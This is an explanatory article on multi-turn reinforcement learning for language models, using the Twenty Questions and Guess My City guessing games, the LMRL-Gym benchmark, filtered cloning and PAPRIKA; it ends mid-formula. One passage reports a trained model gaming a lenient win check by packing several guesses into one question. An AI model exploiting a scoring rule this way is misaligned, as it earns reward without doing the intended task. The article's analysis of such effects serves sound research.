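# Multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models on question-asking games

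## Question-asking games as a decision problem

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a language model on the outcome of a whole conversation, while the more common practice, single-turn fine-tuning, scores or imitates each reply by itself. The difference matters when a reply is useful mainly for what it makes possible later, as a question usually is. Researchers have therefore studied multi-turn training on two guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. In both, the model being trained is the guesser. It asks questions to find a hidden object or city, and an oracle (a program or a second model that is given the target) answers them. The game ends when the guesser names the target or has used its twenty questions.

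*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) includes Twenty Questions and Guess My City in a benchmark of eight language tasks and gives a sample of each. In the Twenty Questions sample, the guesser asks whether the object is an animal (no), whether it is inanimate (yes), whether it is found outside (yes) and finally whether it is a river, which is right. Guess My City also allows open questions. In its sample, the guesser asks the oracle for a favourite traditional dish from its hometown, and the oracle describes nasi goreng, a fried rice dish. This answer narrows the possible cities far more than most yes-or-no answers could. Later the guesser asks whether the city is near water, learns that it is on the coast, and names Jakarta.

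Both games use the same scoring. The guesser loses one point for every question that does not name the target and none for the question that does. The river game therefore scores −3, a lucky first guess would score 0, and a guesser that never finds the target scores −20. Asking whether the object is found outside was sensible because it ruled out the contents of a house, but it lost one point, just as a pointless second question about an animal would have. A good question earns nothing extra when it is asked, and improves the final score only by reducing the number of questions the guesser needs afterwards.

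### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning treats such a game as a series of decisions. The state is the conversation so far, and an action is what the guesser produces next. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A language model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability to every continuation of a text. The guesser receives a reward after each action, here −1 or 0, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the game.

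The guesser cannot see the target, so the game is a partially observable Markov decision process. The latest answer, such as "Yes", is almost useless without the question before it and the earlier answers, so the state has to be the entire conversation. Abdulhai and colleagues make the problem tractable in the usual way, by joining all the text so far into one state.

Many methods also shrink distant rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

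G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), which trains a guesser with a separate model that judges its questions, sets γ to 0.95 in both games. A point lost on the twentieth question then counts about 0.38 times as much as a point lost on the first.

Three further quantities carry most of the theory:

- The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.
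- The value V(s) is the expected return from state s before the choice of an action, which makes it the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

State values, action values and their difference, the advantage, all depend on the guesser's policy. The same question can have a high value for a guesser that will use the answer well and a low value for one that will ignore it. The advantage is useful in practice because, as *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, learning that one action has better consequences than another is easier than learning the actual return of either.

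### One conversation, two lengths

A language model writes a question token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The token view treats each token as an action, while the turn view treats the whole question as one action, after which the oracle's reply becomes part of the next state. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method that uses both views together, assigns the reward to the complete response in the turn view and to the last token of the response in the token view, with zero for every earlier token.

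If each question is eight tokens long, a full game of Twenty Questions has 20 decisions when each question counts as one action and 160 when each token does. The result comes only at the end, so credit for it has to be assigned back over that many steps to reach the opening question. Treating each question as one action shortens the game but greatly increases the number of possible actions. GPT-2, the model in most of the early experiments, picks each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and a program can score every one of them. There are more than 10³⁷ strings of eight tokens, too many for any program to list. Zhou and colleagues describe this dilemma as a choice between token-level methods, which face extremely long horizons, and turn-level methods, which face an enormous action space of variable size.

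The discount factor also has to change between the turn-level and token-level views. If a question has L tokens, a discount of γ per turn is equivalent to γ^(1/L) per token. With γ at 0.95 and eight tokens, that is about 0.994. Using 0.95 per token instead would weight a loss ten questions ahead at less than 2 per cent of its full value, compared with 60 per cent in the turn-level view.

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) raises a less obvious objection to the token view. The state grows by one token at a time within a reply but by a whole block of outside text between replies, and the paper argues that this mixture makes values harder to learn. The turn view has a different weakness, which is that it gives every token of a question the same credit. In a question about whether the object is a berry, the first few words are the same as in many other questions, and only the word "berry"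 distinguishes it. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates the problem of how much credit each action deserves from the problem of how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. In these games the questions are short, and the first problem is more pressing.

The games are small compared with the tasks now given to language-model agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes those tasks as typically taking 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely reaching 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more in total.

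### Eight objects and five questions

An even smaller game shows the difficulty precisely. The oracle has picked one of eight equally likely objects and always answers truthfully. The guesser may ask any yes-or-no question. As in Twenty Questions, it loses one point for each question that does not name the target and nothing for one that does. Rewards are not discounted. Because the objects are equally likely, the only thing that matters about the conversation is how many objects remain possible.

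Working up from one remaining object gives the values under best play. With one object left, the guesser names it, so the value is 0. With two left, the guesser names one of them and has a half chance of losing a point before naming the other, so the value is −0.5. With four left, the guesser loses a point by asking a question that splits them evenly, which leaves two objects and gives a value of −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. With eight left, an even split leaves four, so the value is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5.

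In one recorded game, the guesser narrows the eight objects to four, asks the same question again, narrows the four to two, names the wrong one, and then names the right one. The return is −4.

| Turn | Question | Objects left | Reward | Return from here on | Value before | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | halving | 8 → 4 | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | the same again | 4 → 4 | −1 | −3 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
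| 3 | halving | 4 → 2 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong name | 2 → 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | right name | target named | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the repeated question has a nonzero advantage. The guesser loses a point and still faces the same four objects, so the question's Q-value is −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, one point below the value of the state. Naming the wrong object has an advantage of zero because, with two objects left, no better action was available, and the Q-value is an average that includes the games in which the same guess would have been right.

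Real guessers waste turns in this way. Zhou and colleagues show a failed game of Twenty Questions played at the end of training. The guesser works out that the object is a wind instrument, rules out four such instruments, and then uses its last nine questions to ask whether it is a clarinet, even though the oracle answers no each time.

Without the table, a return of −4 does not prove that the guesser made a mistake. A guesser that halves until two objects are left and then names them scores −2 or −3, but other strategies are equally good on average. With four objects left, naming them one after another loses 0, 1, 2 or 3 points with equal probability, and the mean loss of 1.5 is exactly the same as for halving. A guesser can therefore halve the eight objects once, name three wrong ones in a row and then name the target. That game has five questions and a return of −4, the same as the game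 in the table, but every advantage in it is zero because it contains only bad luck and no blunder.

Working out which actions caused a good or bad result is the credit assignment problem. The crudest solution gives every action the same credit. If we subtract the expected score of −2.5 from the recorded game's score of −4, all five questions receive −1.5, including the flawless ones. Li and colleagues object to this in multi-turn training because turns contribute unequally to the final reward. Zhang makes a similar point about longer tasks, where a wrong step at turn 3 and each of the dozens of correct steps after it receive the same penalty.

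Scoring each question only by the points lost from that turn onward still misranks the questions, although it seems fairer. The scores are then −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, so the opening question, which was perfect, ranks worst, and the last one, which nobody could have got wrong, ranks best. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes the same distortion in agents that search the web, where a reward at the end either over-credits the last step or under-credits the earlier decisions that mattered.

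Credit assignment is nevertheless a fairly mild problem in these games. Abdulhai and colleagues say that Twenty Questions puts less emphasis on it than some of their other tasks. In their maze data, for example, only the games that began close to the goal reach it, so a learner can easily attribute success to skill when it came from a lucky start. A guessing game has at most twenty turns and no such head starts, though an easy target or a lucky guess can still make poor questions look good.

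### Learning from results and learning from estimates

The policy gradient is the most direct way to turn scores into training. The guesser plays some games, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights so that actions with a high score become more probable and actions with a low score less so. In symbols, the direction of the adjustment is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ψₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where θ stands for the weights, J for the expected return and ψₜ for the score of the action at step t. The log-probability of a question is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a score for the question passes unchanged to each token in it.

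The score can be the return of the whole game, the return from that turn on, or the advantage. Without a discount, all three give the same gradient direction on average. They differ in how much the estimate varies between batches of games, and this variance is the main problem with the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance.

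During training, the relevant values are those of the guesser's current policy rather than those of best play. For example, a guesser with four objects left might halve them half the time and repeat an old question the other half, but play perfectly once two are left. Its value at four objects is −2.5. Halving has a Q-value of −1.5 and so an advantage of +1, while repeating has a Q-value of −3.5 and an advantage of −1. The update therefore makes halving more likely and repeating less likely. If the advantages were computed from the values of best play, none could be positive, since no action beats the best one.

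But the training program does not have these values and has to estimate them. Monte Carlo methods estimate them by playing games to the end and averaging the returns. Good and bad questions can lead to the same return. With four objects left, a guesser that halves the set and then plays perfectly loses one or two more points, while a guesser that wastes a question first loses two or three. A loss of two points is possible in both cases, so only an average over many games can distinguish them.

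Bootstrapping does not wait for the end. It replaces the rest of the game with the estimated value of the next state, so that after each action there is already something to learn from:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This quantity, the temporal-difference residual, measures how much better or worse one step turned out than estimated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that a Monte Carlo target requires the entire episode, while a bootstrapped target is available at every step.

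With the correct values, the residuals of the recorded game are 0, −1, 0, −0.5 and 0. The −1 comes from the repeated question, which was a mistake. The −0.5 comes from the wrong name and is entirely luck, because a right guess there would have produced +0.5, and the two average to the guess's advantage of zero. The five residuals add up to −1.5, which is the difference between the return of −4 and the −2.5 that the guesser could expect at the start.

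All this depends on the values being right. They usually come from a critic, a model trained to estimate them, and its errors can shift blame from one question to another. Suppose the critic treats two "yes" answers as two steps of progress and values the state after the repetition at −0.5, as if only two objects were left. The residual of the repeated question is then −1 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 0, so the wasted turn goes unpenalized. The halving question that follows gets −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, even though it was a good question.

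Most current methods that train a critic mix the two approaches. Generalised advantage estimation computes Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 it returns the residuals δₜ. At λ = 1 it returns the actual result from that turn on, minus the estimated value, which in the recorded game gives −1.5, −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The opening question again gets a negative score, but errors in the estimated values of later states no longer affect that score. According to Li and colleagues, a larger λ reduces bias but increases variance.

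The guesser can learn online, by playing new games during training, or offline, by extracting the best behaviour it can from a fixed set of good and bad recorded games. Abdulhai and colleagues focus on offline methods, because so much written conversation already exists, and include online methods for comparison. New games cost little when the oracle is a model, but Zhou and colleagues note that they are slow and expensive when the answers have to come from people or live web servers.

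Offline learning cannot replay the recorded game with a better second question. But if another game in the set contains a halving question asked with four objects left, a bootstrapping method can join the opening of one game to the continuation of the other and learn a line of play that no single recorded game contains. If the set has no such question, the critic has to estimate its value without an example, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a guesser trained to maximize such estimates often plays poorly, with badly inflated value estimates. An online guesser can ask the question and see how the game ends.

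## How LMRL-Gym builds and scores the two games

Comparing offline with online learning on the same game requires a set of recorded games and an oracle that can play new ones. LMRL-Gym, which Abdulhai and colleagues released in 2023 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, supplies both for each of its eight tasks. Even purely offline learning needs the oracle to test the guesser, because a low error on unseen text, though a fair sign of progress in ordinary supervised training, does not mean that the guesser will find the object sooner. Human players are too slow for the thousands of test games needed over the course of training, so the benchmark uses a game engine in the text games and a language model in the conversations.

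The tasks are meant to test five abilities. Strategic decision-making is planning over several steps. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of follow-up questions in Twenty Questions. Complex language requires the model to combine knowledge from pretraining with the patterns of the task. The other three are credit assignment, coping with partial observability, and trajectory stitching, the benchmark's name for joining parts of different recorded games.

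Five of the eight tasks are text versions of puzzles and board games. The model navigates a maze, tidies away stale food in a simulated house, and plays Wordle, chess endgames and full games of chess against the Stockfish engine. The other three tasks are conversations. They are the two guessing games and Car Dealer, in which the model sells a car to a simulated buyer who may want a discount, a long list of features or a quick deal.

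### From 1,000 conversations to 100,000

Language models wrote both sides of the recorded guessing games. The researchers first had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, play about 1,000 games of each kind against itself. For Twenty Questions, a program picked one of 158 objects at random with equal probability and inserted it into the oracle's prompt. The prompt contained four worked examples, including ones showing that a computer uses electricity and that a cup is not furniture. It also included instructions to answer yes or no, and to go by the most typical case when both answers could be true.

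The guesser's prompt contained the earlier questions and answers, an instruction to ask the question that would narrow down the possible objects the most, and advice to branch out when stuck. After nineteen questions, the guesser received a different prompt with an instruction to make a single final guess. The recorded play therefore derives from a model explicitly instructed to ask informative questions, and a learner that imitates it picks up some of that habit before any reinforcement learning begins.

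The researchers then fine-tuned two smaller models on these conversations, one on the guesser's lines and one on the oracle's, and had them play each other to generate 100,000 games. There are 158 objects, so the original set has about six GPT-3.5 games per object and the final set has more than 600. The games are spread roughly evenly over the objects, which belong to 17 categories. The guesser finds each object in at least one game, so an offline learner has an example of success for every object.

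Guess My City follows much the same procedure with 100 of the world's most populous cities and about 1,000 final games per city. Because the oracle can answer in full sentences, its prompt includes an instruction not to name the city or its country. Zhou and colleagues, who reuse both games, add a program that replaces any oracle answer containing the city's name with a fixed refusal to answer.

The 2023 text of the benchmark paper is inconsistent about the smaller models. The main text describes both the guesser and the oracle as GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters), but the appendix describes both as FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with about 3 billion. The appendix is more specific, adding that the FLAN-T5-XL oracle also answers the questions when the researchers evaluate a trained guesser. But the paper's list of limitations mentions smaller GPT-based models as simulators, which fits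 the main text better. This matters because a larger oracle would probably make fewer mistakes, and a guesser's score depends on the answers it receives. The guessers that the benchmark trains are clearly GPT-2 medium in both games.

### Recognising a correct guess

The score depends on which question names the target, so a program has to recognise that question. LMRL-Gym uses a tagger from NLTK, a Python library for language processing, to label each word's part of speech. A question counts as a correct guess if it ends with the target's name and contains no other nouns. If the target is a river, "Is it a river?" ends the game. "Is it a river or a lake?" doesn't count because "lake" is also a noun, and "Is a river what it is?" doesn't count because the name comes too early. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude "Is the object a river?", because "object" is a noun. The program presumably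 makes an exception here, since the prompt for the final guess ends with "Is the object" for the guesser to complete.

The strictness of this test affects what a guesser learns. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) also trains a model on Twenty Questions, but counts a game as won as soon as a question contains the target anywhere. The model learned to ask about a category and list a few of its members in the same question, for example whether the object is a vegetable such as a carrot, an onion or a potato. This let it check the category and three guesses in one turn. Under LMRL-Gym's noun test, the guesser would lose a point for the same question even if the object were a carrot, and would still have to name the carrot separately.

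Under the reward rule, a guesser that finds the object with its twentieth question scores −19, only one point more than the −20 for never finding it. A guesser that finds it with its fifth question scores fifteen points more than one that needs twenty. The return therefore mainly measures speed, and two guessers with the same average return can have quite different success rates.

### What the recorded games contain

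| | Twenty Questions | Guess My City |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | 158 objects | 100 cities |
| Recorded games | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of games in which the guesser finds the target | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Average return | −17.3 | −18.8 |
| Minimum return | −20 | −20 |
| Return that earns a normalised score of 100 | −12.6 | −8.56 |

By these figures, the recorded guessers are poor players, and this is partly intended. If the recorded games were nearly perfect, imitating them would be enough, and reinforcement learning would have little to improve.

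However, the published figures for Twenty Questions are inconsistent. The 69 per cent of games that fail contribute −13.8 to the average return. For the average to be −17.3, as published, the successful games must average about −11.3, which means finding the object on about the twelfth question. The average game would then last 17.6 questions, but the paper gives an average length of 14.9. If the length and the success rate are right, the average return should be about −14.6.

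Guess My City has a similar problem. A success rate of 0.53 and an average return of −18.8 together imply that successful guessers needed almost nineteen questions on average. This is hard to reconcile with games in which one answer about local food can eliminate most of the list. The statistics may come from different versions of the data. The discrepancy matters because the average return is also the midpoint of the benchmark's scale.

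### The normalised score

Returns on different tasks are in different units. A maze can cost 100 points, while a game of chess is worth 1 for a win. Abdulhai and colleagues therefore convert each guesser's average return to a scale on which 0 is the minimum possible return, 50 is the average of the recorded games and 100 is the maximum for the task. For a return above the recorded average, the formula is

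score = 50 + 50 × (return − average) / (maximum − average)

and for a return below it,

score = 50 × (return − minimum) / (average − minimum)

A guesser that averages −13.9 on Twenty Questions is above the recorded average of −17.3, so its score is 50 + 50 × 3.4 / 4.7, or about 86. The paper gives 87.1 for this result, and rounding in the published inputs can explain the difference. If the recorded average were −14.6 instead, the same guesser would score about 67.

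Rounding can't explain the discrepancies in other entries in the paper's results table. For example, a guesser trained by plain imitation averages −17.0 on Guess My City, which converts to a normalised score of about 59, but the paper reports 30.0. A score of 59 would put the guesser above the average of the games it imitated, while 30.0 puts it well below. Raw returns are better for comparing results on these two games because they at least correspond directly to the number of questions that missed.

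The normalised scale also changes slope at 50, the recorded average. Above the average, using one fewer question per game adds about 11 points in Twenty Questions and 5 in Guess My City. Below it, using one fewer question adds about 19 and 42 points respectively. In Guess My City, a guesser that improves from −20 to −18.8 gains 50 points, while one that improves from −18.8 to −12.5 gains about 31, although it saves five times as many questions. A ten-point difference can therefore reflect a large or trivial improvement, depending on the game and where the guesser started.

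### How far perfect play could go

A score of 100 does not represent perfect play in the guessing games. For the maze, the researchers found the maximum by running an optimal policy from every starting position, and for Wordle they used a strong scripted player as a loose upper bound. The paper gives no similar derivation of −12.6 for Twenty Questions, but the reasoning from the previous section's eight-object game can be applied to 158 objects to provide one.

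Suppose the guesser splits the remaining objects as evenly as possible with each question. After six questions it has lost six points, and the 158 objects have been divided into 64 groups, of which 34 contain two objects and 30 contain three. It now names the objects in its group one by one. In a group of two this loses 0 or 1 more points, an average of 0.5, and in a group of three it loses 0, 1 or 2, an average of 1. Since 68 objects are in groups of two and 90 are in groups of three, the average further loss is

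(68 × 0.5 + 90 × 1) / 158 ≈ 0.8

and the expected return is about −6.8. This is the best that any strategy of yes-or-no questions can achieve under the scoring rule, but only on the following assumptions:

- All 158 objects are equally likely. The program that picks the object ensures this.
- The guesser knows the list. It can learn the list from the recorded games, because LMRL-Gym uses the same objects in training and testing. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) has a separate set of 367 Twenty Questions tasks for testing, besides 1,500 for training.
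- The oracle is always right, and the guesser can predict its answer for every object on the list.
- A suitable question always exists, so that some short yes-or-no question divides whatever objects remain into two nearly equal halves.

The last two assumptions are doubtful. Many objects are found both indoors and outdoors, for example, and an oracle that has to answer for the typical case will not always answer as the guesser expects. Questions that split the set evenly also become harder to write as the set shrinks. Three fruits and two tools are easy to separate, but five kinds of fruit may differ only in ways that the oracle cannot reliably answer questions about. A realistic optimum is somewhere below −6.8, but finding out how far below would require testing the particular oracle.

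It is probably well above −12.6, however, because a player that never tries to halve the remaining possibilities can almost reach that score. Suppose the 17 categories contain about nine objects each and the player knows them all. It asks about one category after another until the oracle says yes, which takes about nine questions on average, and then names the objects in that category one by one, which loses about four more points. Allowing for the games it fails to finish in twenty questions, this player averages about −13, or roughly 96 on the normalised scale. This strategy still relies on truthful answers and a known list of objects.

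A guesser at −13.9 misses about twice as often as ideal halving would, although its normalised score of 86 suggests that the game is nearly solved. With −6.8 as the maximum, its score would be 66. On the published scale, a guesser that reached −6.8 would score about 162.

For Guess My City, the same calculation with 100 cities gives about −6.1, compared with the benchmark's maximum of −8.56. The best possible return is higher than −6.1, because the calculation assumes questions with two possible answers and the guesser can also ask open questions. A two-answer question can at best halve the cities, but a question about the local language might divide them into twenty groups at once. The best possible return therefore depends on how much the oracle's answers reveal.

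When researchers reuse the game, the size of the object list affects how good a given return is. *Q-SFT* (2024), a later offline method, takes its chess, Wordle and Twenty Questions tasks from LMRL-Gym. Zhou and colleagues also use a version of Twenty Questions with only ten of the objects. With ten objects, perfect halving gives a return of −2.8, and naming each object in turn gives −4.5. A return of −6.8 would therefore be close to the best possible with the full list, but worse than naming each object in turn with the short one.

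### Twenty Questions as a test of credit assignment

Abdulhai and colleagues remark that Twenty Questions tests partial observability and complex language more than credit assignment, and the game's construction supports this. A guesser can raise its score considerably by learning which 158 objects the game uses, since a model that has only been pretrained might consider thousands of others. It can also learn which phrasings the oracle answers reliably, or how to name an object so that the noun test accepts it. None of this requires tracing a result back through a dozen turns to the question that caused it, and simply imitating successful games can teach much of it.

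A better score on Twenty Questions is therefore weak evidence that a method assigns credit better. The comparison is more informative if the methods start from the same model, learn from the same games and face the same oracle, so that only the rule for assigning credit differs. Even then, it helps to look at the questions, because better credit assignment should lead to fewer questions that rule nothing out, like the repeated question in the eight-object game, and not just to quicker guesses once the category is known. The maze is a more direct test because its data were designed to make lucky successes look like the result of skill.

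Still, the high failure rate in the recorded games creates one real credit assignment problem. In a failed game, the number of points lost from turn t onward is always 21 − t, whatever the guesser asked. A guesser that narrowed the object down to two candidates before running out of turns gets the same returns as one that asked twenty useless questions. By the published success rate, 69 per cent of the recorded Twenty Questions games failed. A learner can only discover that a failed game contained good questions by comparing it with successful games that passed through similar positions. The position is the whole conversation, so exact matches become rare after the first few turns, and the learner has to recognise when two differently worded conversations leave roughly the same objects possible.

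## Fine-tuning on single replies and on the best games

The simplest ways to train a guesser do not compare a failed game with a successful one that passed through a similar position. Papers on multi-turn training often group these methods as "single-turn", although the methods ignore different things.

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on recorded games. It adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded questions as probable as possible:

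maximise E[ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The average is over the recorded games, and aₜ is the question the recorded guesser asked in conversation sₜ. The formula does not include the return. A failed game counts for more than one that succeeds on the third question, because it supplies twenty questions to imitate instead of three.

Preference tuning, a common late stage in the training of chat assistants, optimises a reward for the next reply only. In its standard form, a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of replies gives each reply a score R(s, a), and training maximises

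E[ R(s, a) ]

over replies that the model itself writes, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The oracle's answer and the rest of the game affect this score only if R already anticipates them.

The eight-object game shows what can go wrong if R is only the game's reward for the next turn. Naming one of the eight objects loses 7/8 of a point on average, while a halving question loses a full point, so training produces a model that names one object after another. This averages −3.5, compared with −2.5 for halving. If R were instead the Q-value under best play, the same procedure would produce perfect play.

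Filtered behaviour cloning uses the result of the whole game, but only to decide which games to imitate:

maximise E[ 1(G ≥ c) Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term 1(G ≥ c) is 1 if the game's return G is at least the cut-off c, and 0 otherwise. Training therefore gives full weight to every question in a kept game and ignores discarded games.

### Can single-turn training teach information seeking?

Zhou and colleagues claim that single-turn reinforcement learning cannot, by construction, train a model to seek information over several turns. They reason that such a method trains the model to solve the whole problem in one reply, so it does not reward a reply that only prepares for the next one. A travel assistant trained this way would produce a plan without first asking what the traveller likes, and an agent at an unfamiliar command line would not start by reading the manual.

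The argument holds for preference tuning with a reward R that judges each reply as a finished answer, but not for every R. Zhou and colleagues' own method depends on this limit, because it keeps the single-turn training procedure but replaces the reward model with a learned estimate of how the whole conversation will turn out.

Behaviour cloning, by contrast, can teach a model to seek information if the recorded guessers did so, as they did to some extent in LMRL-Gym. But it does not distinguish the recorded questions that helped from those that didn't. Zhou and colleagues put this objection more mildly, writing that models trained on single turns "often fail" to assign credit effectively.

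The argument mostly doesn't apply to filtered cloning of whole games. If an opening question tends to shorten games, it will appear more often in the kept games than in the full set, so the clone will ask it more often. Zhou and colleagues list filtered supervised learning among the single-turn methods, but the works they mean filter single replies. In their own experiments, they filter whole games and treat the result as a baseline that doesn't use reinforcement learning.

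Researchers have applied policy gradients, preference tuning and filtering both to single replies and to whole games, so readers cannot tell from an algorithm's name whether training is single-turn.

### Keeping the best tenth

In both guessing games, Abdulhai and colleagues keep the 10 per cent of recorded games (about 10,000) with the highest returns. Based on the published success rates, these are roughly the fastest third of successful games in Twenty Questions and the fastest fifth in Guess My City.

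The filter cannot separate good questions from bad ones within a game. The recorded eight-object game with the repeated question scores −4. A cut-off of −4 keeps this game, so the clone imitates the repeated question too, while a cut-off of −3 removes the game and its two good halving questions because of one mistake. A learner capable of trajectory stitching, one of the abilities that LMRL-Gym tests, would keep the halving questions and drop the repeated one.

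Successful games with wasted questions are easy to find. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* includes one in which a trained guesser identifies an orca with its ninth question. The guesser had established at the start that the animal was a mammal, but it still used its sixth question to ask whether the animal was a shark. If a filter kept this game for fine-tuning, the model would be trained to ask the shark question too.

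Luck is a more serious problem. Suppose half of the recorded eight-object games come from a guesser that halves until two objects are left, and half from one that names objects in turn. The halving guesser always scores −2 or −3. The naming guesser does worse on average, but a quarter of its games, or 12.5 per cent of the whole set, score 0 or −1 by luck, which is higher than any halving game. The best tenth therefore comes entirely from the worse guesser, and the clone learns to open by naming an object.

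With 158 objects the effect is weaker, since naming objects at random finds the target within ten questions in only about 6 per cent of games. But the same problem arises with smaller gambles, such as starting with a question about one narrow category. The guesser wins quickly if the target happens to be in that category, and the kept games include the gambles that succeeded but not the identical ones that failed.

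The filter also ranks games about different objects against each other. If most guessers find a dog in six questions and a stapler in fifteen, a badly played game about the dog can rank above an excellent one about the stapler. The fastest tenth of games may not include every object. Ranking the games separately for each object would remove this bias, but lucky guesses would still affect the ranking.

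Filtering can also leave the clone without examples of the positions it will face. Abdulhai and colleagues trained one model on all the recorded full games of chess and another on only the games that the recorded player won. The model trained on wins made more illegal moves (35 per cent against 25) and had a much lower return. They explain that the model never won, so the positions and play in its real games did not resemble the winning games closely enough. Guessing games have a milder version of this problem, because games won quickly contain few examples of what a struggling guesser should ask on the fifteenth turn.

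### Why the filter is hard to beat

Filtering still corrects common mistakes efficiently. The guesser from earlier plays perfectly except when four objects are left, where it splits them evenly half the time and repeats an old question the other half. If the filter keeps every game that scores −3 or better (62.5 per cent of them), the share of repeated questions at four objects falls from a half to a sixth. If it keeps only the best quarter, all the kept games score −2 and none contains a repeated question. One round of imitation then removes the mistake, without a critic or an estimate of any question's value.

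Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 on a fixed set of recorded Twenty Questions games. Plain cloning averaged −16.8, filtered cloning −15.4 and the best variant of their own method −14.1. The filter alone accounted for about half of the best variant's improvement over plain cloning. Filtered cloning also trains quickly. On one of their tasks it converged in less than a day, while a method that estimates a value for every token took more than ten days. They regard beating filtered cloning as the sign that the reinforcement learning in a method is working.

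In the online form, the guesser plays new games, the training program selects the best ones, and the guesser imitates them before playing again. Zhou and colleagues keep a fixed number of recent games and train on the best tenth, so the cut-off rises as the guesser improves.

Filtered cloning is close to a policy gradient. If all the games come from the current guesser and the cut-off stays fixed, the update is exactly the policy gradient from earlier, with a score ψₜ of 1 for every question in a kept game and 0 for the rest. Filtered cloning then maximises the probability of reaching the cut-off rather than the average return, so a game one point short of the cut-off counts the same as a complete failure.

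In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, online filtered cloning improved quickly and then stopped improving, even with more data. One possible reason is that in the eight-object game, once the guesser stops repeating questions, its games score −2 or −3 depending only on which of the last two objects it names first, so the filter selects only for luck. Another reason is that the guesser can only imitate questions it already asks. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the gap between online filtered cloning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, to a lack of exploration and weaker credit assignment.

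One of their chess experiments tests whether the better games alone explain PPO's advantage. The PPO model won 88 per cent of endgames, while a clone fine-tuned on games from PPO's last ten rounds of training won only 41 per cent. This suggests that PPO learns something from its scores that imitation misses. However, a clone trained on enough games should come close to the player it copies, so part of the gap may be due to too little data.

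### PAPRIKA: pairs of games about the same target

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) introduces PAPRIKA, which keeps the simplicity of filtering but compares games about the same target and also learns from the bad ones. The researchers wanted a model to learn to gather information in general, not just to win guessing games, so that it could solve new kinds of task without further training. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and ten groups of text tasks.

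| Task group | Replies come from | Turn limit | Training tasks | Test tasks | Training tasks solved at least once | Pairs of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | model | 20 | 1,499 | 367 | 84.0% | 1,259 |
| Guess My City | model | 20 | 500 | 185 | 95.8% | 479 |
| Customer service | model | 20 | 628 | 200 | 96.0% | 603 |
| Murder mystery | model | 20 | 203 | 50 | 95.1% | 193 |
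| Wordle | program | 6 | 1,515 | 800 | 45.3% | 687 |
| Cellular automata | program | 6 | 1,000 | 500 | 73.7% | 715 |
| Mastermind | program | 12 | 1,000 | 500 | 38.9% | 389 |
| Battleship | program | 20 | 1,000 | 200 | 39.8% | 390 |
| Minesweeper | program | 20 | 1,000 | 200 | 46.6% | 465 |
| Bandit | program | 21 | 81 | 1 | 100% | 80 |

A task is one hidden target, such as a particular city. In customer service the model diagnoses a fault by questioning a customer, and in cellular automata it infers the rule that turns one row of zeros and ones into the next. In the bandit group it spends 20 turns trying buttons with different chances of a reward, then says which is best. The researchers have the model reason in writing before each move in the six program-run groups, but not in the two guessing games.

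Both guessing games differ from LMRL-Gym's versions. In both, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, plays the oracle. The targets in Twenty Questions include famous people, historical events and scientific concepts as well as objects, which makes the game harder. However, the guesser's prompt gives the target's category, such as clothing, which makes it easier.

To collect games, the researchers let the untrained model attempt each training task 20 times, or 100 times in Mastermind, where it rarely succeeded. They wanted varied games that still made sense, so they combined a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, with min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set this fraction to 0.3, so if the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the model can only choose among tokens with a probability of at least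 0.15.

In the first of two training stages, the model imitates successful games, with at most one game of each length per target. Half of the 17,181 games in this stage come from the two guessing games. This is filtered cloning with the filter applied to each target separately, so games about an easy object cannot crowd out all the games about a hard one.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. For each target, the researchers pair the fastest successful game with a random game that failed or took substantially longer. They chose the worse game at random because this gave more varied data and better results than always taking the worst one. For a game h, let

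m(h) = Σₜ log [ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π_ref is a fixed copy of the model. This measures how much more probable the guesser's side of the game is under the new weights than under the reference. The oracle's words do not count. Training then maximises

E[ log σ( β m(h_w) − β m(h_l) ) ]

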